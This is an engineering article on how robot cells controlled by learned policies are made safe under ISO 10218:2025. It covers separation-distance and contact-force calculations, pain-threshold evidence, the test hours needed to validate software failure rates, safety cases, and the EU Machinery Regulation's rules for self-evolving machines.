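ISO published both parts of ISO 10218 in February 2025, and national bodies are adopting them. The US version is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. According to The Robot Report's *A3 releases full three-part national safety standard for industrial robots* (2026), Parts 1 and 2 were approved on 21 August 2025 and replace the 2012 edition. Part 3, approved on 7 October 2025, sets requirements for companies that use robot cells, which ISO 10218 doesn't cover. A3 released all three parts in a single 403-page document on 29 October 2025. The web store of the American National Standards Institute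 (ANSI) currently lists no amendments.

The EU's Official Journal listed the two ISO parts as harmonised standards under the Machinery Directive on 7 September 2026, according to IBF Solutions. A company that follows them can now presume it meets the legal safety requirements they cover. Nelson Shea expects the 2011 edition to be withdrawn in spring 2027.

### A stop that does not depend on the task program

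The central design choice in a conventional cell is to keep the task program out of the safety function, so that opening the gate stops the arm whatever the program commands. Engineers therefore don't need a failure rate for the program, and they can change how the arm picks up parts without recalculating the gate function's probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH).

Software outside the safety function can help prevent accidents. Ding and colleagues used a laser sensor to make their robot stop for obstacles, but left this feature out of the safety calculation because they hadn't established its reliability. A learned policy that steers around people could play the same role. It might make collisions rarer, but the integrator would still size the safeguards as if the policy didn't exist. Relying on the policy to protect people would raise the question of how to approve learned software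 as a safety function.

Because of this independence, the integrator has to assume that the arm may approach a boundary at its highest permitted speed with its heaviest load, even if the task program never does that. The cell may therefore need more space or a lower speed limit than the task seems to require.

The task program can still endanger people if no safeguard covers a hazard, such as a part flying out of a fast-moving gripper. The integrator can build a fence that will stop the part, or add a safety function that keeps the gripper closed during fast motion. Otherwise, the safety of people outside the fence depends on the policy releasing the part only over the conveyor.

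## How safe distances, speeds and contact forces are calculated

ISO 10218-2:2025 includes two methods for protecting people from a moving robot arm. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot so that it comes to rest before a person can reach it. The integrator has to calculate how far away people must be when the stop begins. Power and force limiting permits contact but keeps the force and pressure below set limits, so the integrator has to calculate how fast the arm may be moving when it touches someone. Both calculations depend on the arm's speed, load and posture, and a learned policy can change all of these.

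### The separation distance

Suppose a laser scanner watches the floor around an arm, and a worker walks towards it. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) quotes the definition of the protective separation distance: the shortest permissible distance between any moving hazardous part of the robot and any person in the shared workspace. The formula for it comes from ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it is now in a binding annex of ISO 10218-2:2025. It adds six distances:

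S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The first term is how far the person moves before the robot stops. v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, T_r is the time the safety system needs to react, and T_s is the time the arm needs to brake. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the integrator assumes 1.6 m/s, a walking speed that *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) traces to ISO 13855, a standard for positioning safeguards. Someone who runs or lunges can move faster.

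The robot keeps moving at speed v_r during the reaction time, which gives the second term. It then covers the braking distance S_s. The intrusion distance C is how far a hand or foot can get into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. The last two terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

If the arm slows down at a constant rate a, it stops after v_r/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is half of v_r, so it travels v_r²/(2a). Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, used a reaction time of 0.15 s, a deceleration of 2.5 m/s² and an allowance C of 0.25 m for a Universal Robots UR10e arm. With these values, a walking speed of 1.6 m/s and no measurement errors, the distances in metres are:

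| Contribution | Robot at 1 m/s | Robot at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 0.88 | 1.52 |
| Robot's travel before braking | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Robot's braking distance | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Intrusion allowance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | 1.48 | 2.87 |

For any robot speed v, the total is 0.49 + 0.79v + 0.2v². Doubling the speed quadruples the braking distance, but this increase accounts for less than half of the extra 1.39 m. The faster arm also takes 0.4 s longer to stop, and the person walks another 0.64 m in that time. Stronger brakes would therefore shorten both the robot's path and the person's.

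The same formula gives the highest speed the robot may have when a person is at distance d:

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT_r)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT_r − v_h

With the values above, the arm may move towards a person at up to 1.41 m/s from 2 metres away and up to 0.56 m/s from 1 metre away, and it must be at rest once the distance falls to 49 cm. Many cells use a simpler version with three zones. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes one in which the robot runs at full speed while the person is in the outer zone, slows down when they enter the middle zone and stops when they enter the inner zone.

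The separation distance is only as accurate as the stopping data used to calculate it. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives an example for a UR10e moving at 5 m/s, with a reaction time of 4 ms, a stopping time of 100 ms and a stopping distance of 50 mm. The separation distance comes to 0.236 m, before adding the intrusion distance and the error in the person's position. But an arm that slows evenly from 5 m/s to rest in 100 ms travels 250 mm, which increases the separation distance to 0.436 m. An integrator should use stopping times and distances measured in the same stop.

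### When the arm may touch someone

Power and force limiting uses different limits for two kinds of contact. In a quasi-static contact, the arm traps a body part, such as a hand between the gripper and the conveyor, and keeps pressing. In a transient contact, the arm strikes a body part that can recoil, and the contact lasts less than half a second. Tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one, so the force and pressure limits for transient contact are twice the quasi-static ones. The limits for the skull, forehead and face do not increase for transient contact.

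Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, point out a common case that doesn't clearly fit the definition of either transient or quasi-static contact. Many arms back away as soon as they detect a collision. If such an arm pins a hand to a table for a tenth of a second, the hand can't recoil, but the contact is short. An integrator who classes this contact as transient will allow twice as much force as one who classes it as quasi-static.

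A contact must also stay within separate limits on force and pressure. Pressure is force divided by the area of contact, so the same push does more harm through a narrow edge than through a flat pad. For example, suppose the pressure limit for a hand is 200 newtons per square centimetre. A gripper edge that touches 0.2 cm² of skin reaches this limit at 40 newtons, which is below the force limit of 140 newtons for a trapped hand. IBF Solutions notes that the pressure limits matter most for sharp-edged tools and workpieces.

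### How the pain limits were measured

The limits are based on pain because people feel pain before they are injured, and because researchers can measure its onset in volunteers. The main source is a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which pain began. These tests covered only slow, sustained pressure, so the doubling for short contacts comes from other biomechanical studies. Earlier recommendations from Germany's accident insurers supplied further reference values, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026).

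The evidence in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* suggests that a contact at the limit will often hurt but will seldom cause an injury worse than a bruise. According to the paper, ISO/TS 15066 and related studies use the third quartile of the measured pain thresholds as the representative value. Three quarters of the volunteers' thresholds are at or below that value, so most volunteers would feel some pain there. In the paper's own trial, volunteers began to feel pain below the published limits and reached the most pain they could bear above them. Very few of those who went that far had even minor bruises.

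Later trials used impacts, which resemble a collision with a robot more closely than slow pressure does. In *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, Park, Han and colleagues (2019) tested 90 Korean men at 15 places on the body. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* reports a trial that tested 37 people at two places on the body with two contact surfaces. Its results differed considerably from those of other studies because each study used different contact conditions. There is still no agreed way to combine such results into a single set of limits.

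ISO 10218-2:2025 kept the limit values from ISO/TS 15066:2016, as both Zanella and colleagues and Hartmann and colleagues found. Zanella and colleagues report that the limits are now in Annex M, which is guidance, although the main text refers to it. The new edition also calls for a specific risk assessment of contact with the head or face.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot's controller can limit speed more directly than the force of a future collision, so the integrator needs to convert the force limit into a speed limit. In the standard's model, the robot is a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part is a mass m_H at rest, and the tissue between them is a spring of stiffness k.

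On contact, the spring compresses, slows the robot and pushes the body part away. The force peaks when both masses move at the same speed, because the spring stops compressing at that moment. Momentum is conserved, so this common speed is m_R v/(m_R + m_H). The kinetic energy has then fallen by

½ m_R v² − ½ (m_R + m_H) × (m_R v/(m_R + m_H))² = ½ μ v²

where μ = m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H) is called the reduced mass. It is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. The lost energy is now in the spring, and a spring that pushes with force F stores F²/(2k). Setting ½ μ v² equal to F²/(2k) gives

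v = F / √(μk)

If F is the force limit for the body part, v is the highest speed at which the arm may hit it. Zanella and colleagues note that this speed is the same whether or not the two masses then bounce apart, because the force has already peaked. However, the model assumes that the motors don't keep pushing during the impact and that tissue behaves like a perfect spring.

### A hand and a chest

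*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the body values from the 2016 edition of ISO/TS 15066. The force limit is 140 newtons for both the hand and the chest. The hand has a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and an effective mass of 0.6 kg. The chest is softer, at 25 newtons per millimetre, but its effective mass is 40 kg because the rest of the trunk also resists the push.

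In the standard's calculation, the robot's mass equals half the mass of its moving parts plus the mass of its load, including the tool. An arm with 16 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load of gripper and workpiece therefore counts as 10 kg.

If the hand can recoil, the limit doubles to 280 newtons. The reduced mass is 10 × 0.6/10.6 = 0.566 kg, and the highest speed is

280/√(0.566 × 75,000) = 1.36 m/s

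For a chest that can recoil, the reduced mass is 10 × 40/50 = 8 kg, and the highest speed is

280/√(8 × 25,000) = 0.63 m/s

The robot arm has to approach a person's chest at less than half the speed allowed for the hand, even though the force limit is the same and the chest is softer. The trunk is heavy and hardly moves when hit, whereas the lighter hand is pushed away, so more of the arm's energy goes into compressing tissue in the chest.

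The result reverses when the body part is trapped. ISO/TS 15066 has no separate speed formula for this case. Zanella and colleagues propose treating a trapped body part as infinitely heavy, which makes μ equal to the robot's mass, and using the lower quasi-static limit. The arm may then approach the chest at 0.28 m/s but the hand at only 0.16 m/s, less than an eighth of the speed for a free hand. A speed that is safe for a free hand can therefore be far too fast near a table edge, where the hand could be trapped.

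The formula can be badly wrong about the force on a trapped hand. Kirschner and colleagues drove four commercial arms against a device that measures collision forces. For a Techman TM5 arm moving at 0.28 m/s, the formula predicts about 260 newtons on a trapped hand. The device recorded 427 newtons at one position and 292 newtons at another, 20 cm further from the arm's base. The team concluded that integrators shouldn't use the formula to estimate impact forces on a trapped hand. Integrators can use it to choose a speed at which to start testing, but they have to measure the actual force.

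### Inputs that a learned policy can change

A task program normally fixes the load, route and tool angle, so an integrator can calculate limits for the motions the arm will actually make. A learned policy sets some of these variables itself.

A learned policy can change the load by picking up the wrong object or more than one, as the Erlangen policy did with its bags. The table shows how the speed limits (in metres per second) change if the arm from the last example lifts 5 kg more than expected, so that it counts as 15 kg.

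| Contact | Robot counts as 10 kg | Robot counts as 15 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to recoil | 1.36 | 1.35 |
| Chest, free to recoil | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Hand, trapped | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Chest, trapped | 0.28 | 0.23 |

The extra load hardly matters for a free hand, because the hand's own small mass determines the reduced mass, but it matters more for the chest and for any trapped body part. The load can also make the robot take longer to stop. If it lowers the deceleration from 2.5 to 2 m/s², the separation distance required at 1 m/s grows from 1.48 to 1.69 m.

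Posture affects how heavy the arm is in a collision. The standard's estimate of half the moving mass plus the load ignores this, but the effective mass at the point of contact follows from

1/m_R = uᵀ J B⁻¹ Jᵀ u

Here u is the direction of the impact, J is a matrix that converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point, and B is a matrix that describes the inertia of the joints and links. J and B change as the joints turn. For example, when an arm is almost straight, its joints can hardly yield to a push along its length, so it acts like a much heavier object in that direction.

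Zanella and colleagues calculated this mass for a Franka Emika Panda arm in positions throughout its workspace. The standard's estimate was usually too high. For a chest that can recoil, the speed limit based on that estimate was only 57% of the average limit based on the posture-dependent mass. In some postures, though, the estimate can be too low, which makes the speed limit too high. Kirschner and colleagues point out that braking distance also depends on posture. If a policy takes a new path around an obstacle with the arm stretched out, a stopping test done with the elbow bent may not cover it.

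The tool's orientation determines which surface would hit someone. In the earlier example of a gripper edge, the pressure limit allows 40 newtons on a trapped hand, or 80 in a short contact with a free hand. The robot's speed limit for contact with a free hand then falls from 1.36 to 0.39 m/s. A policy can cause this drop in a single movement by turning the gripper 90 degrees to reach an awkward part. Turning a long tool outwards also brings the nearest moving part closer to people, which uses up some of the separation distance.

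The separation formula uses the robot's speed towards the person, so the required distance depends on the direction of motion. If a programmed arm always swings away from a walkway, the integrator might justify a short distance on that side. But a learned policy that issues ten commands a second could reverse the swing at the next command. In that case, the integrator can either assume the robot's top speed in every direction or have the safety controller continuously monitor the robot's actual speed and direction.

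### What worst-case values cost

A limit calculated for one motion may be wrong for the next, so the integrator has to either use the worst values the policy could produce or restrict those values with something more reliable than the policy. A smaller gripper can make it impossible to pick up two objects at once, and a safety function can cap the arm's speed or keep it out of postures where it is hard to stop. Software that checks each command can also hold the arm to a limit that changes with its posture.

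Using worst-case values can make a robot very slow. If a policy usually moves at 1 m/s but may reach 2 m/s, the scanner has to trigger at 2.87 m instead of 1.48 m. If the arm might hit someone's face, the force limit is 65 newtons and does not double for short contacts. The 10 kg robot may then move at only 0.14 m/s, so a one-metre movement takes over 7 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds at the speed allowed for a free hand. According to Zanella and colleagues, most industrial installations can't track which body part is near the arm, so they have to apply the strictest limit everywhere.

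Separation monitoring can also slow a robot down. Parma and colleagues simulated an arm moving parts for just over four hours near a person whose movements they had recorded earlier. Under the standard speed formula, the arm averaged 15% of its planned speed, partly because the formula assumes the person will keep walking towards the robot at a constant speed.

Better measurements can recover some of this speed. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) notes that the safety distance can be shorter if the system calculates the braking time for the current motion instead of always assuming the longest braking time. It also describes methods that track a person's whole body and let the arm keep working with someone only about 20 cm away. These methods must measure the person's position continuously, so the protection depends partly on how reliable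 the tracking system is.

Kirschner and colleagues estimate that it takes about 5.2 hours to measure three contact points for two body parts and adjust the robot's speed until the contact forces are within limits. They write that the integrator has to repeat this work whenever the cell changes, so even a small adjustment could mean up to a day of lost production.

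## Why tests before start-up do not cover a robot that changes

An integrator validates a robot cell for a particular task, tool, workspace and software version. If the supplier later retrains the policy, some of the test results no longer apply. If people's safety depended on the policy, proving the policy safe by testing alone would take millions of hours without a dangerous failure, and those hours might have to be run again after an update.

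### Which test results survive an update

Tests before start-up provide evidence about the cell as the integrator tested it. Retraining changes that cell by replacing its software, and a more capable policy may also bring new goods, a different gripper or a larger workspace. The test results then no longer describe the cell in use. Intertek similarly argues that validation used to rely on predictable paths, a fixed operating envelope and clearly defined fault states, and that the original validation may no longer hold if a robot learns after installation.

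Learning does not change the cell after the test if the policy is frozen, because training has already ended. The arm's motion still varies from one image to the next, but this needn't matter if an independent safety controller protects people. If the integrator tested the gate stop at top speed and full load, in the posture where the arm is hardest to stop, the measured stopping distance also covers every motion that is easier to stop.

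That result would also remain valid after an update to the policy, unlike results that depended on how the old policy behaved. For example, the integrator may have measured contact forces with the gripper at its usual angle, or used a trial week to estimate how often people enter to pick up dropped parcels. New goods can make such results obsolete even if nobody retrains the policy.

### How many hours a failure rate would take

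Suppose a policy has to steer the arm around workers, with no separate safeguard, and someone wants to show by testing that it fails dangerously less than once in a million hours. That is the upper limit for PL d. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives

T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3/λ

For a rate of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the required test time T is about 3 million hours. That would take one robot running continuously 342 years, or 1,000 robots 125 days. One dangerous failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from a guidance annex of IEC 61508 that is stricter because its hours match the lowest rate in each band. At 95% confidence, it gives 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1,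 which covers rates from 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ per hour, and 30 million for SIL 2, which covers rates from 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶.

The 95% confidence level means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*). It does not mean that the system is 95% likely to be safe.

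Spreading the hours over 1,000 robots also weakens the evidence. Daniels and Tudor point out that running a million copies of a program for an hour each does not show that one copy will run for two hours. In their example, a program that mishandles 29 February starts on 1 March 2016, runs for about 35,000 hours without a fault, and fails on 29 February 2020. Similarly, 1,000 robots that work only from April to August never encounter low winter sun, and if they share a policy, any mistake in it affects all of them.

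Safety standards don't require this test. PFH mainly quantifies random hardware failures, and the standards address software faults through the development process. An assessor would need the 3 million hours if the test were the only evidence.

Engineers disagree about whether software has a failure rate. Daniels and Tudor object that the usual models assume the same chance of success on every run, which is seldom true. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, agree that software doesn't break as hardware does, but argue that its errors occur unpredictably because its inputs arrive unpredictably. Their reasoning applies to a learned policy, which may issue a dangerous command only when an unusual image arrives. The policy's failure rate therefore depends on the warehouse where it is used. If the policy keeps learning, the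 rate can also change over time, and Butler and Finelli note that a changing rate takes even more testing to establish.

### Whether old hours count for a new policy

According to Daniels and Tudor, any change to the software restarts the count unless someone can justify keeping the earlier data. The railway standard EN 50129, cited in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015), similarly recommends a million operating hours over at least two years for the two highest grades, with detailed records of even minor changes.

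Weekly updates would make the count impossible to finish, because each new version would restart it. A fleet of 1,000 robots runs for 168,000 hours in a week. If no dangerous failure occurs in that time, this supports only a dangerous failure rate below 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and that limit is too high even for PL b.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how far prior knowledge can shorten a test. Suppose an assessor is confident to degree θ, before testing, that the failure rate is no higher than a very low target ε. After n hours without failure, the confidence that the rate is below a less strict limit p is at least

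θ / (θ + (1 − θ) e^(−(p − ε)n))

If θ is 90%, p is 10⁻⁶ per hour and ε is a hundredth of p, 755,000 hours of testing are enough for 95% confidence, about a quarter of the original 3 million. If θ is only 10%, the test takes 5.2 million hours.

They then ask how much more testing an updated version needs. Their example is a self-driving car that has covered 69 million miles without a fatality, enough to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The table gives their results and equivalent figures, calculated by the same method, for robots whose old policy has passed the 755,000-hour test.

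| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles for the car | Further hours for the robots | Time for 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | None |
| 99% | 19 million | 0.21 million | 9 days |
| 80% | 170 million | 1.9 million | 80 days |

At 80% confidence, the new version needs over twice as much testing as the old one did, because the assessor's strong initial belief was about the old design. For the new version, the assessor has only the weaker judgement that it is probably no worse.

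A supplier might base that judgement on its record of past updates. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a formula for judging a development method by its record. If the method has succeeded in all n past uses and nothing else is known, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten good updates would give 92%. Reaching 99% would take 98 good updates, or nearly two years of weekly releases, and someone would have to establish that each update was no worse than the version it replaced. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability.

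Safety evidence is easier to reuse when only the surroundings change than when the robot itself changes. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) covers a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions. In its example, the software stays the same and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 new summer ones. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

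### Bounding the motion instead of proving the policy

An integrator can avoid the count by not relying on the policy for safety. If an independent safety function limits the arm's speed and reach, the integrator only has to validate those limits. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Context-Aware Safety*, which gives FORT Robotics' view, argues that testing cannot establish safety when the combinations of behaviour and surroundings are effectively unlimited. It recommends enforcing rules such as limits on speed and load. FORT sells equipment for this purpose, but the counting argument supports the same conclusion.

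Zhao and colleagues likewise suggest that simple safety subsystems without machine learning could justify much of the confidence in a vehicle whose learned core keeps changing. They add in a footnote that changes to the core also change the failures the subsystem has to handle. For example, an old policy might drive a robot arm into its monitored boundary once a week, and a new one once a minute. The safety function then has to stop the arm about 10,000 times as often. The brakes and contactors wear faster, so a PFH based on the old number of switching cycles is too low.

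A boundary on the arm's reach also does nothing about a part that the policy releases in mid-swing.

### Testing and releasing an update

A supplier can run every new version through the same suite of recorded or staged tasks. This catches many regressions if the supplier compares the results task by task. But even if a policy passes all 10,000 tasks in a suite that represents its normal work, its true failure rate could be 3 in 10,000. At one pick every ten seconds, that is about one failure every nine hours. Most would be harmless, but passing the suite doesn't rule out a rare dangerous one. The suite also goes out of date when the goods change, and developers who tune each version to pass it may raise the score more than they improve the policy.

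Fixing every failure that turns up brings diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the frequent faults early and the rare ones stay in the software. Littlewood and Strigini analyse data from a command and control system in which total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Simulation can supply far more trials than a test cell. The science news service idw reports that researchers at the Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, try out changes to a robot's behaviour in a digital twin first. But if a simulation's bags never sag, its trials won't reveal a policy that drops sagging bags. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts that simulation may make it feasible to test a complete system sufficiently if there is high confidence in its realism, but concludes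 that each software version of a self-driving car needs some testing on the road.

After simulation, the supplier can run the real arm at reduced speed, which gives people more time to react and makes impacts milder. But if the arm follows the same path at a quarter of the speed, its accelerations are only a sixteenth as large. A suction cup that would lose a heavy parcel at full speed may hold it easily in the slow test.

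Many software companies release updates in stages. They give an update to a few users, watch for problems and then extend it to the rest, and they can roll back to the previous version if needed. Suppose a new robot policy fails dangerously once every 10,000 hours. Ten robots that run it for a week have an 85% chance of showing no such failure. If the supplier then installs it on 1,000 robots, they will have about 17 dangerous failures a week. Staged release therefore limits the damage from common faults but is unlikely to reveal rare ones before the policy reaches every robot.

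Rolling back to an earlier policy depends on someone noticing the fault, and it can't undo an injury. That policy may also no longer suit the cell if the integrator has fitted a new gripper or the customer has changed its packaging. A continually learning policy has no earlier version to return to unless the software saves copies.

### Arguing safety in a structured case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. For a parcel cell, the main claim might be that the arm won't injure anyone in the packing hall. Narrower claims support it, such as that the arm stops before a person can reach it, and each rests on a test or calculation. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for building the part of the argument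 that concerns a learned component. A companion method, SACE, covers the whole system in its environment, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*.

The structure of a safety case makes it easier to find what an update has invalidated. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) proposes storing each piece of evidence with a version number and a list of the inputs that produced it. For a learned policy, that list should identify the exact network, because the checksum of the robot's safety settings doesn't cover it. If the supplier replaces the network, the integrator can then find every result that relied on the old one.

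Murphy et al. (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, describe a procedure for working back through the assurance argument after a change to find which claims the old evidence still supports. They note that cost matters when engineers have no ready method for deciding whether a result still holds. Rerunning a simulation overnight may take less work than analysing whether the old run still applies, but measuring contact forces again means stopping the robot cell.

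A safety case can't make up for missing evidence. Littlewood and Strigini find that combining a developer's good record with a long failure-free test increases confidence, but not dramatically. A safety case can also rest on a false assumption. If the assumption is that nobody walks behind the conveyor, updating the safety case after every release won't protect a cleaner who does.

### How companies handle changes now

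Companies already find the initial safety work difficult. *Robot Safety in Industry 4.0* (2025), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA, draws on a winter 2024 survey of 203 automation specialists across Europe and 20 in-depth interviews. Interviewees said that safety compliance for robots without fences can take over 20% of the engineering effort in large companies, mostly for assessing and reducing risks. Of the 50 people who answered a question about obstacles to risk assessment, 72% cited a lack of data and tools, 66% problems with processes such as balancing safety against performance, and 60% a shortage of expertise.

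Just over half of 110 respondents thought smart tools could halve the effort of risk assessment. Fraunhofer IPA stands to benefit from that answer because it develops such a tool, described in *CARA* (El-Shamouty, Sompura and Jacobs, 2024). The survey shows that the work is expensive, but we can't tell how much of it companies redo, because the study's executive summary gives no figures on how often they repeat validation after a software update.

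Interviews about certified software in other fields give some idea of what may happen with robots. Participants in *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) said they reuse as much evidence as possible after minor changes. The vendor and the evaluator negotiate how much, and trust between them is important. The study concludes that current certification practices are incompatible with frequent releases. It also quotes a rule under which a certified product with a vulnerable version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, did not need recertification.

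Kirschner and colleagues estimate that contact-force measurements for a collaborative cell take 5.2 hours. Repeating them every week would take an integrator about 270 hours a year for each cell, not counting the time needed to review the rest of the risk assessment. A supplier that retrains its robot's policy every week would therefore have a strong incentive to call each update minor.

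## How standards and law treat learned software

Whether an update counts as minor depends largely on what the learned software does. A learned policy may move the arm while a fence, a gate switch and a conventional safety controller protect people. A neural network could also protect people, by detecting them in camera images and stopping the arm when someone comes too close. An error by this detector can leave the arm moving towards someone, whereas an error by the policy behind the fence usually just damages a parcel. The detector is a safety function, so it needs much stronger evidence that it works.

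A network can become a safety function without any change to its software. If a robot slows down when its cameras show a person nearby, the slowing is extra protection as long as the safeguards don't rely on it. But if the integrator later shrinks the scanner zones because the robot slows down anyway, the safeguards rely on the network, which makes it a safety function.

### What the technical standards cover

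ISO 10218:2025 appears to contain no requirements specific to machine learning, but its general rules still apply to learned software. The integrator has to assess a learned policy as part of the application. A network that stops the arm to protect people has to meet the grade required for a protective stop, normally PL d or SIL 2.

It is hard to show that a network meets such a grade. PFH covers random hardware failures, so it doesn't measure how often a trained network on a working chip will overlook a person. For conventional software, engineers write down what the program must do and check the code against that. But nobody can specify what a person looks like in every possible image, and engineers can't tell whom a network will miss by reading the numbers inside it.

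ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2024, gives a way to sort these cases. Its usage levels describe what the AI does. The robot examples in the table are illustrations. The report contains guidance, not requirements, so a company can't claim certification to it.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Robot example |
|---|---|---|
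| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, able to make its decisions automatically | A network finds a person in a camera image and stops the arm |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, unable to make its decisions automatically | A network looks for signs of a dirty scanner lens, while conventional logic controls the stop |
| B1 | Development tool for a safety function that can decide automatically | An AI tool generates the stopping rule that the safety controller later runs |
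| B2 | Development tool, with no automatic decision by the resulting function | An AI tool helps design a warning display, and a person decides whether to stop the arm |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A learned policy drives the arm into its monitored boundary, so the safety function has to act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated well enough not to affect it | A network on a separate computer predicts when a gearbox will need servicing |

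A learned policy that controls a robot behind a fence can belong to level C even though it plays no part in protecting anyone, because the extra stops it causes wear out the brakes and contactors.

The report also defines three technology classes, based on how well engineers can justify the AI. Existing functional safety standards are sufficient for Class I. A small decision tree that sets an arm's speed from two distance readings might belong here, because an engineer can read every branch and test every outcome. Those standards are not sufficient on their own for Class II, but engineers can identify the properties the AI needs and additional methods for demonstrating them. A person detector in a cell with fixed cameras and controlled lighting might qualify if its developers can define the conditions and test it thoroughly within them.

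Class III covers AI for which no such set of methods is known. A vision-language-action model might fall in this class if an integrator relied on it to judge, from a free-form instruction and camera images, whether moving near a person is safe. The same model could do other work at level D without such a justification, as long as it is soundly separated from the safety functions.

ISO and IEC have been developing this guidance into ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. It was still a draft in 2025, and whether it has been published since is unconfirmed. Even after publication, following it wouldn't automatically count as proof of compliance with EU law, because only harmonised standards listed in the EU's Official Journal have that effect.

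### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It covers machines and safety components sold separately, including software. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but products listed in Annex I are subject to stricter procedures.

Part A of that annex has two entries for machine learning, one for safety components sold separately and one for systems built into a machine. Both apply to "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". Manufacturers of these products must involve a notified body, an independent organisation with official authority to assess products.

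The manufacturer can choose among three kinds of assessment by a notified body. The notified body can examine a specimen of the design, after which the manufacturer checks that production matches it. It can also approve and supervise the manufacturer's whole quality system, or examine each unit, which may suit a one-off cell. For a system built into a machine, compulsory assessment covers only that system, so the notified body would examine a cell's person detector but not its conveyor. If the detector already has its own certificate, building it into a machine doesn't require another third-party assessment.

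A learned policy that only moves the arm doesn't ensure a safety function, so it falls outside both entries even if it learns every night. Industrial robots have no entry of their own in Annex I. An integrator can therefore assess a fenced cell that runs a learned policy without a notified body, but the cell must still meet the general requirements in Annex III.

Annex III sets three requirements for the control systems of machines with self-evolving behaviour that operate with varying levels of autonomy. They apply whether or not the learned software performs a safety function, although the recording requirement covers only safety software.

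The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. Safety-rated software limits can keep an arm within its movement space, but the task is harder to enforce. If a manufacturer defines the task as moving one bag at a time, a policy that grasps two bags is acting outside its task, and no limit on the arm's position will stop it. Defining the task as moving up to 5 kg of bags would make compliance easier, but the risk assessment would then have to cover everything the arm might do with 5 kg.

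The machine must also record data about the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems, and the data must be kept for one year. A person detector that decides ten times a second makes about 315 million decisions in a year of continuous work. The provision doesn't specify how much detail to record about each decision, and a log of "person" or "no person" would do little to explain a missed detection without the image the detector used. The data are only for demonstrating compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request, so the provision gives an injured worker no direct right to them.

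The machine must be correctable at all times so that it remains safe. For a policy that keeps learning, a manufacturer might provide a way to stop the learning and restore a saved version.

Under a rule for all control systems, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during a learning phase. A robot may therefore learn a quicker route but must not learn to raise its own safety-related speed limit.

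The Regulation also requires better software records than a checksum of the safety settings. The machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of changes to installed software. A log of safety software versions uploaded after sale must remain available for five years. An inspector should therefore be able to find out that someone replaced a motion policy, although the five-year log covers only safety software.

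### When retraining makes the user a manufacturer

Under EU law, whoever makes a substantial modification to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine, including a new conformity assessment. A change counts as a substantial modification only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or new measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

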